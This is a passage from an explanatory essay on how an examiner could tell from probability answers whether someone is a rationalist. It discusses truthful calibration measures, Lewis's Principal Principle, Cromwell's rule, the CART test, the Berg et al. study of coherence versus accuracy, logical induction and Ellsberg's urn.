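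Suppose an expert answers 300 questions, of which 100 are about flips of a fair coin and 200 have answers the expert knows for certain. An honest expert says 50% for each coin flip, 0% when the answer is certainly "no", and 100% when it is certainly "yes". If the coin lands heads 55 times, the 50% reports are off by 0.05, and the calibration error averaged over all the questions is about 0.017. A dishonest expert also says 50% for ten of the questions whose answer is certainly "no". Now 55 of the 110 reports of 50% have come true, so the calibration error is exactly 0. The lie makes the Brier score worse, because each of those ten reports adds a penalty of 0.25, while an honest report would add none.

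In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues found that every existing measure they examined could reward lies like this. They designed a new measure under which an honest expert's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible expected penalty.

Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can remove the temptation completely if the respondent sees each answer before the next question. They assume only that, with enough questions, the measure gives almost no error to calibrated reports and a clear error to miscalibrated ones. Suppose the respondent is asked whether each of ten fair tosses will land heads, then asked ten questions whose answer is certainly "yes". About one time in a thousand, none of the tosses lands heads. An honest expert then has ten reports of 50% that all proved false, followed by ten correct reports of 100%.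 Someone who keeps saying 50% has twenty reports of 50%, exactly half of which came true, so a measure that gives better scores to records that look calibrated will score the dishonest record better. This example assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the score, but the full proof doesn't.

Gokul and colleagues keep the remaining incentive to lie small by taking an ordinary calibration score, subtracting an allowance for bad luck, and adding a small share of the Brier score. As the number of questions grows, the most an expert can gain by lying becomes a tiny fraction of the score. Earlier work had already found measures that make honesty exactly optimal if the respondent has to submit all the reports before seeing any answers.

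These measures encourage experts to say what they believe, but they are not designed to detect ignorance. In the alternating-weather example, the forecaster who says 50% every day still has almost no calibration error, and only the small share of the Brier score penalizes them.

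## Which answers show that someone is not a rationalist

In its strictest sense, "rationalist" means "Bayesian". *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* calls standards like this the axiomatic approach, because they require only that a person's beliefs and choices be consistent with one another. By this standard, an incoherent set of answers shows that someone is not a rationalist, and nearly everyone fails.

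A looser reading of "rationalist" requires that a person's beliefs be reasonable given their evidence. A coherent respondent can fail this standard, like the one who thought an ordinary coin from a shop till had two heads. The loosest reading requires only that the person sincerely try to reason well. The physicians who were dismayed when Tversky and Kahneman showed them their contradictions may have met this standard, even though they failed the strictest one.

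Many writers also expect a rationalist to act well. In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, a 2009 post reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes rationality as having a mental map that matches the territory and choosing actions that lead to outcomes you prefer. Stanovich's *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018) calls these epistemic and instrumental rationality. The examiner's game tests mainly the first, because the respondent states probabilities and makes no choices.

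### A coin that the respondent knows is fair

Suppose the respondent is certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, knows nothing else relevant, and gives heads a probability of 0.7. This breaks none of the laws of probability, because they don't connect beliefs about chances with beliefs about outcomes. But it seems unreasonable, and it violates the *Principal Principle*, which Lewis proposed in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. Under this rule, supposing that the chance of an outcome is *x*, you should give the outcome a probability of *x*, unless you have evidence that bears on the outcome other than through its chance.

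Lewis introduces the rule with a questionnaire. In one question, the coin is weighted off-centre, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and thousands of tosses of similar coins have given about 90% heads. If you somehow remain certain that the chance is 50% this time, you should still give heads a probability of 50%, because the evidence is relevant to the outcome only as evidence about the chance. Your certainty may be unreasonable, but that is a separate mistake. Lewis compares the rule to a moral code that forbids robbery but requires anyone who does rob to rob only the rich.

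In another question, the coin has already been tossed and a fairly reliable witness says it landed heads. You should now be close to certain of heads, even though the chance just before noon was 50%. The respondent's best defence of 0.7 is therefore that they have heard something about the result. The examiner can rule out nearly every version of this defence by asking before the toss.

The respondent might also not be sure that the coin is fair. In Lewis's last question, you give a probability of 27% to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance, and 51% to an 80% chance. Your probability for heads should then be

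0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

An examiner can ask for these four numbers and check the sum. Even if the respondent names only the three possible chances, any answer below 0.35 or above 0.8 fails.

A respondent could also deny that objective chances exist, as de Finetti did, and refuse to answer questions about them. Lewis thought that we have the concept of chance whether we like it or not. Breaking Lewis's rule does not expose someone to a Dutch book. Someone who pays $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if a fair coin lands heads will lose $0.20 on average, but might win. A bad answer is therefore evidence that the respondent is unreasonable, but not that they are incoherent.

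### Certainty about something that could be false

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed that nobody should start with a probability of 0 or 1 for a claim that logic doesn't settle. He called this *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley recommended leaving a small probability, such as one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise, even astronauts who returned with samples of the cheese couldn't change your mind. Lewis requires the same of any reasonable starting point, for the same reason.

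However, a respondent may have a good reason for reporting 1 for a contingent claim. They may have rounded 0.996 to two decimal places, or they may have learned that the claim is true, since conditionalising on E always gives E a probability of 1. Cromwell's rule applies to what someone believed before they had any evidence, and every respondent already has some evidence by the time an examiner questions them.

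A report of 0 can be reasonable too when there are infinitely many possibilities. If a spinner is equally likely to stop at any point on a circle, no ordinary positive number is small enough to be the probability of each point. Lewis avoids probabilities of 0 here by allowing *infinitesimals*, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

The examiner can learn more by asking what would change the respondent's mind. Suppose the respondent gives probability 0 to the moon being made of cheese and 0.001 to astronauts returning with cheese samples, but says they would raise the first probability to 0.5 if the astronauts did return with cheese. The first probability should be at least 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, so no Bayesian could give all three answers. If the respondent says that nothing could change their mind, they avoid the contradiction but fail Lewis's standard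 of reasonableness.

### An absurd belief that contradicts nothing

Suppose the respondent gives the claim that the moon is made of cheese a probability of 0.99 and its negation 0.01. Lewis doesn't say what separates reasonable from unreasonable beliefs. He thinks we make the distinction even if we can't analyse it, so the examiner has to rely on judgement.

The respondent's best defence is unusual evidence. A young child whose parents and teachers all say that the moon is made of cheese may be reasonable to believe them. The examiner should therefore ask what the evidence is and how strong the respondent thinks it is. To go from one in a million (odds of 1 to 999,999) to 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1), a respondent needs evidence that is about 99 million times as likely if the moon is made of cheese as if it isn't. A respondent who can offer only a rumour has to say that they started with a much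 higher probability, and no calculation can show that this starting point is wrong.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, quote the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, whose minimal standard is that rational people don't hold beliefs that conflict with the available data and sound reasoning from it. The rocks that astronauts brought back from the moon are such data. A respondent who gives a probability of 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese, and accepts that genuine rocks would rule this out, must give at most 0.01 that the rocks are genuine. The examiner can then ask about the laboratories that studied the rocks, the people who handled them and so on. The respondent will either contradict an earlier answer or have to accept a growing list of unlikely claims. The list can't prove that the respondent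 is irrational, but it makes unusual evidence a less believable explanation for their answers.

### Standard reasoning problems

Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

Suppose Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. The probability that a married person is looking at an unmarried person is 1, even though we don't know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. A respondent who accepts these facts and reports anything below 1, such as the tempting answer of 0.5, is incoherent. This one answer is enough to show with certainty that the respondent is not a rationalist, as is a probability below 1 for any tautology.

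Such an answer shows only that the respondent is not an ideal Bayesian. They may not have thought of splitting the problem into two cases, which is a poor reason to call them irrational in any other sense. The same is true of a well-known problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. A respondent who is 95% sure of "10 cents" has at least failed to check an easy sum, but may have been tired or in a hurry. One who gets it right may have seen the problem before.

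### Whether the respondent is trying

To find out whether someone reasons sincerely, an examiner might look for double standards. For example, the examiner could describe a study's methods and ask how likely the study is to be sound, then reveal a result the respondent won't like and ask again. If the probability falls, the respondent seems to be making excuses.

But a Bayesian's probability should fall too. Suppose the respondent gives their favourite theory a probability of 0.9 and the study a probability of 0.8 of being sound. A sound study would get the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. The study contradicts the theory. A sound study had only an 18% chance of doing that (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and an unsound one had a 50% chance, so the probability that the study is sound becomes

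(0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.59

The probability of the theory should also fall, from 0.9 to about 0.66. Dismissing the study and staying at 0.9 is more suspicious, but the respondent could still defend it by saying they trusted such studies less than the example assumes.

No answer can settle whether someone is trying to have true beliefs. When the examiner points out a contradiction, the most damaging reply would probably be to admit it and say that they don't care whether their beliefs are true. Even someone who says this may be joking or tired of the examiner. The right attitude is also easy to fake, because anyone can say that they welcome correction.

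### Testing rationality as a skill

Yudkowsky sorted tests of rationality into three levels by their use. A *reputational* test checks a teacher or a school against reality, as realistic fights do for martial arts schools. An *experimental* test lets researchers compare 100 students who learned one method with 100 who learned another. An *organisational* test has to judge individuals who want to pass, such as job applicants, so it must have little random noise and be hard to game.

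The examiner's game needs a test of the organisational kind, because the verdict is about one respondent. The earlier calibration test, with 20 claims at 90%, would be useful in an experiment but not here. If 100 calibrated people and 100 people who are right only 80% of the time took it, about four of the first group and 37 of the second would fail. Researchers would easily see the difference between the groups, but most of the overconfident people would still pass.

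Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, which they describe in their book *The Rationality Quotient*. It includes problems about conjunctions, base rates and overconfidence, as well as puzzles like the one about Jack and Anne. Other parts measure whether people judge arguments by their conclusions and whether they believe in superstitions and conspiracy theories. The full test takes up to three hours, according to a reader's summary of the book, Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017). The team gave it to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 online workers, and gave a shorter form to 372 university students.

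People who did well on the CART also tended to do well on intelligence tests, with a correlation of 0.69 for the full form and 0.50 for the short one. The British Psychological Society's earlier *What intelligence tests miss* reported lower correlations, about 0.20 to 0.35, for individual tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. These figures don't necessarily conflict. Random errors partly cancel in a total over many tasks, so the total usually correlates more strongly than a single task does.

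Ritchie (2017), in his review of *The Rationality Quotient*, objected that a correlation of that size means ordinary intelligence tests explain nearly half of the variation in CART scores, and that Stanovich and his colleagues hadn't checked whether the CART predicts anything important that intelligence tests don't. He agreed that smart people could still do stupid things. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes a later study by Timothy Bates, which found that problems like the one about the bat and ball measured almost the same ability as tests of vocabulary and number skills. Bates had data from 1,570 people, but he used only a few problems of this one type.

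It isn't clear that the CART's subtests each measure a single skill, either. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, gave a Dutch translation to 185 engineering students. All the questions fit on one scale in only two of the 12 subtests. Some of the questions did in three others, and no group of questions did in the remaining seven. The students left about 20% of the answers blank on average, and Tillema and colleagues counted the remaining blanks in the reasoning subtests as wrong, so boredom may have affected the result.

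Parts of the CART are also too noisy to judge one person precisely. Its scientific reasoning subtest has a reliability of 0.67, so about a third of the variation in scores is random. One person's score is therefore typically off by about 0.57 standard deviations (√0.33), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd.

Scattered Thoughts says it was easy to see what most of the questions were testing, and points out that someone who applies Bayes' rule to an obvious exam question may not notice when they need it in real life. Stanovich thinks reasoning problems are informative because people have to choose how to interpret them. In his view, a probability problem is meant to test whether a person sees the statistical question behind the story. Hertwig and Gigerenzer treated this choice as an excuse for wrong answers, since a sensible reader of the Linda problem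 may think the story matters. An examiner who rewords the question to remove the excuse learns whether the respondent can reason about probability, but less about whether they normally do.

### The case for requiring coherence

Someone might argue that a rationalist has to be a Bayesian because incoherent people expose themselves to avoidable losses. These are losses of money in the Dutch book argument and losses of accuracy in a similar argument, which works even for people who never bet.

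For the respondent who gives 0.4 to a Strigli win and 0.45 to a Strigli win in the rain, the nearest coherent reports are 0.425 for both. The table shows the sum of the squared differences between the reports and the truth, so lower numbers are better.

| What happens | Reports 0.4 and 0.45 | Reports 0.425 and 0.425 |
|---|---|---|
| Strigli wins in the rain | 0.6625 | 0.66125 |
| Strigli wins in the dry | 0.5625 | 0.51125 |
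| Strigli doesn't win | 0.3625 | 0.36125 |

The coherent reports are more accurate whatever happens. De Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, every incoherent set of reports can be replaced by a coherent set that is more accurate in every case, and that no coherent set can be improved on in this way. The philosopher James Joyce later used results of this kind to argue that incoherence is a fault in itself, because it needlessly sacrifices accuracy.

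The argument shows that incoherent people could be more accurate, but not that they are less accurate than coherent people, whose beliefs can also be far from the truth. We have to study real people to find out whether those who are more coherent are also more accurate.

### Whether consistent people are more accurate

Berg and colleagues tested this at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. Their interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 and offered them $3 or a Swiss chocolate bar for a short interview about prostate cancer. Of the 133 who took part, 123 were economists.

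The interviewer first asked for the probabilities that a random American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime and that he will die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. The interviewer then said that, among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5% test positive on a first screening test and 2.5% have the cancer. The men had to estimate the probability of cancer given a positive test, and of a positive test given cancer. By the definition of conditional probability,

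P(cancer given positive) / P(positive given cancer) = 2.5% / 5% = 1/2

Someone who answers 10% and 20% is therefore consistent, although the published figures are 34% and 68%. Someone who answers 35% and 60% is inconsistent but much closer to those figures.

Only 24 men gave answers in exactly the right ratio. Another 36 put the probability of cancer given a positive test above 50%, which is impossible with the numbers they had just heard. Even if every man with cancer tested positive, only half of the positive tests would belong to men with cancer.

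The consistent men's beliefs were, if anything, less accurate. Their average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.26, compared with 0.90 for the others, so their answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5 and the others' by about 2.5. Across the 125 men who answered all the necessary questions, inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.042). Inconsistency also didn't predict whether a man had taken the screening test himself. The 22 men who answered 50% to two of the five probability questions were more accurate than those who never did (0.71 against 1.02).

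The study is weak evidence against coherence as a standard for rationalists. It checked each man's consistency with only one pair of answers about one subject. A man who assumed that the test never misses a cancer could say 100% and 50% and pass without thinking much. The accuracy measure depends heavily on guesses about a rare cause of death, because a guess of 10% instead of 2.8% counts as a large error on a logarithmic scale. It is also unclear how many beliefs the measure uses, because the paper gives two in its text and four in a note to its main table.

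Berg and colleagues calculate that their sample had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third. It could easily have missed a weaker one, since the result is compatible with true correlations from about −0.22 to 0.13. Andrews and Sarkar found a link between coherence and accuracy in language models, but it may reflect differences in general ability, and those differences could be much smaller among economists at a conference.

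### Consequences that nobody can see

Strict coherence requires certainty about every logical truth, an ideal that philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that a realistic theory should start from what is possible as far as the person knows. On his approach, a false mathematical claim can remain possible for a person until they learn that it is false, so they can reasonably give it a probability above 0.

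It might seem that a Bayesian could simply treat each logical discovery as a new piece of evidence. But suppose a respondent gives 0.7 to each of these claims about the year 2100 and, without having thought about it, treats them as unrelated:

1. Venice will have more than 1,000 inhabitants.
2. Venice will have inhabitants.
3. Italy will have inhabitants.
4. Europe will have inhabitants.
5. The Earth will have inhabitants.

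The respondent then notices that each claim implies the next. If they rule out the impossible combinations and rescale the rest, their probability for the last claim rises from 0.7 to 0.99. They have learned nothing about the future, and a longer list of intermediate places would have made them even more confident. Rescaling misleads them because they had not considered how the claims were connected, which is different from believing that the claims were unrelated.

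Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). They designed a program that gives probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it has more time to compute. The standard treats the program as buying and selling tickets on these claims at its current probabilities, and requires that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The program's probabilities may contradict one another at any given time, but they approach a coherent set in the long run. For a distant digit of π that it has no time to calculate, the program learns to give each of the ten possibilities about 10%, if no fast method can predict the digit better.

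The program is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that an incoherent respondent can still reason well in a precise sense. The standard doesn't help an examiner, though, because it concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the program would still meet the standard if any finite number of its early reports were changed, so no finite set of answers could refute a respondent's claim to meet it.

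In practice, the defence covers only contradictions that are hard to find, so it doesn't excuse a respondent who thinks "Strigli wins and it rains" is more likely than "Strigli wins".

### Evidence that supports only a range

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Would you rather win $100 if a ball drawn from it is red, or if it is black? And would you rather win $100 if the ball is either black or yellow, or if it is either red or yellow?

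Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. If they just want the better chance of winning, no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, so "red or yellow" must be more likely than "black or yellow", because yellow adds the same probability to each. The second choice implies the opposite.

These people may have a good reason. They know that the probability of red is 1/3, but their evidence allows anything from 0 to 2/3 for black. Suppose they judge each bet by its worst case:

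| Bet | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |

Red then ranks above black, and "black or yellow" ranks above "red or yellow", as in Ellsberg's choices. According to Berg and colleagues, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler go further and argue that it can be irrational to assign exact probabilities to some things, such as wars or a coin you have never seen. They reject the idea that a single set of rules can sort decisions into rational and irrational, and prefer to ask which of two decisions is more rational.

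A respondent who thinks in ranges can't answer accurately when the examiner requires one number for each claim. If they report the lowest probability in their range for each of red, black and yellow, the three numbers add up to only 1/3. Buying all three tickets at those prices would let the examiner pay $0.33 and collect $1, but the respondent wouldn't sell at those prices. They would pay nothing for a ticket on black and wouldn't sell one for less than $0.67. The Dutch book argument fails here because it assumes that people buy and sell at the same price.

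The examiner can allow for this by asking for a lowest and a highest probability, but some answers will still be contradictory. If a respondent gives black a range from 0 to 2/3, then the range for "not black" must be from 1/3 to 1, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A respondent who instead gives "not black" a range from 1/2 to 1 has made a mistake.

A respondent who gives ranges instead of single probabilities can miss a certain profit. Suppose the examiner offers a $1 ticket on black for $0.40 and later offers one on "not black" for $0.50. The respondent turns down both, because each costs more than it would be worth at the lowest probability in their range. But the two tickets together would have cost $0.90 and certainly paid $1. Respondents can also hide ignorance with ranges as well as they can with 50%, since someone who answers "somewhere between 0 and 1" to every contingent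 question will never contradict themselves.
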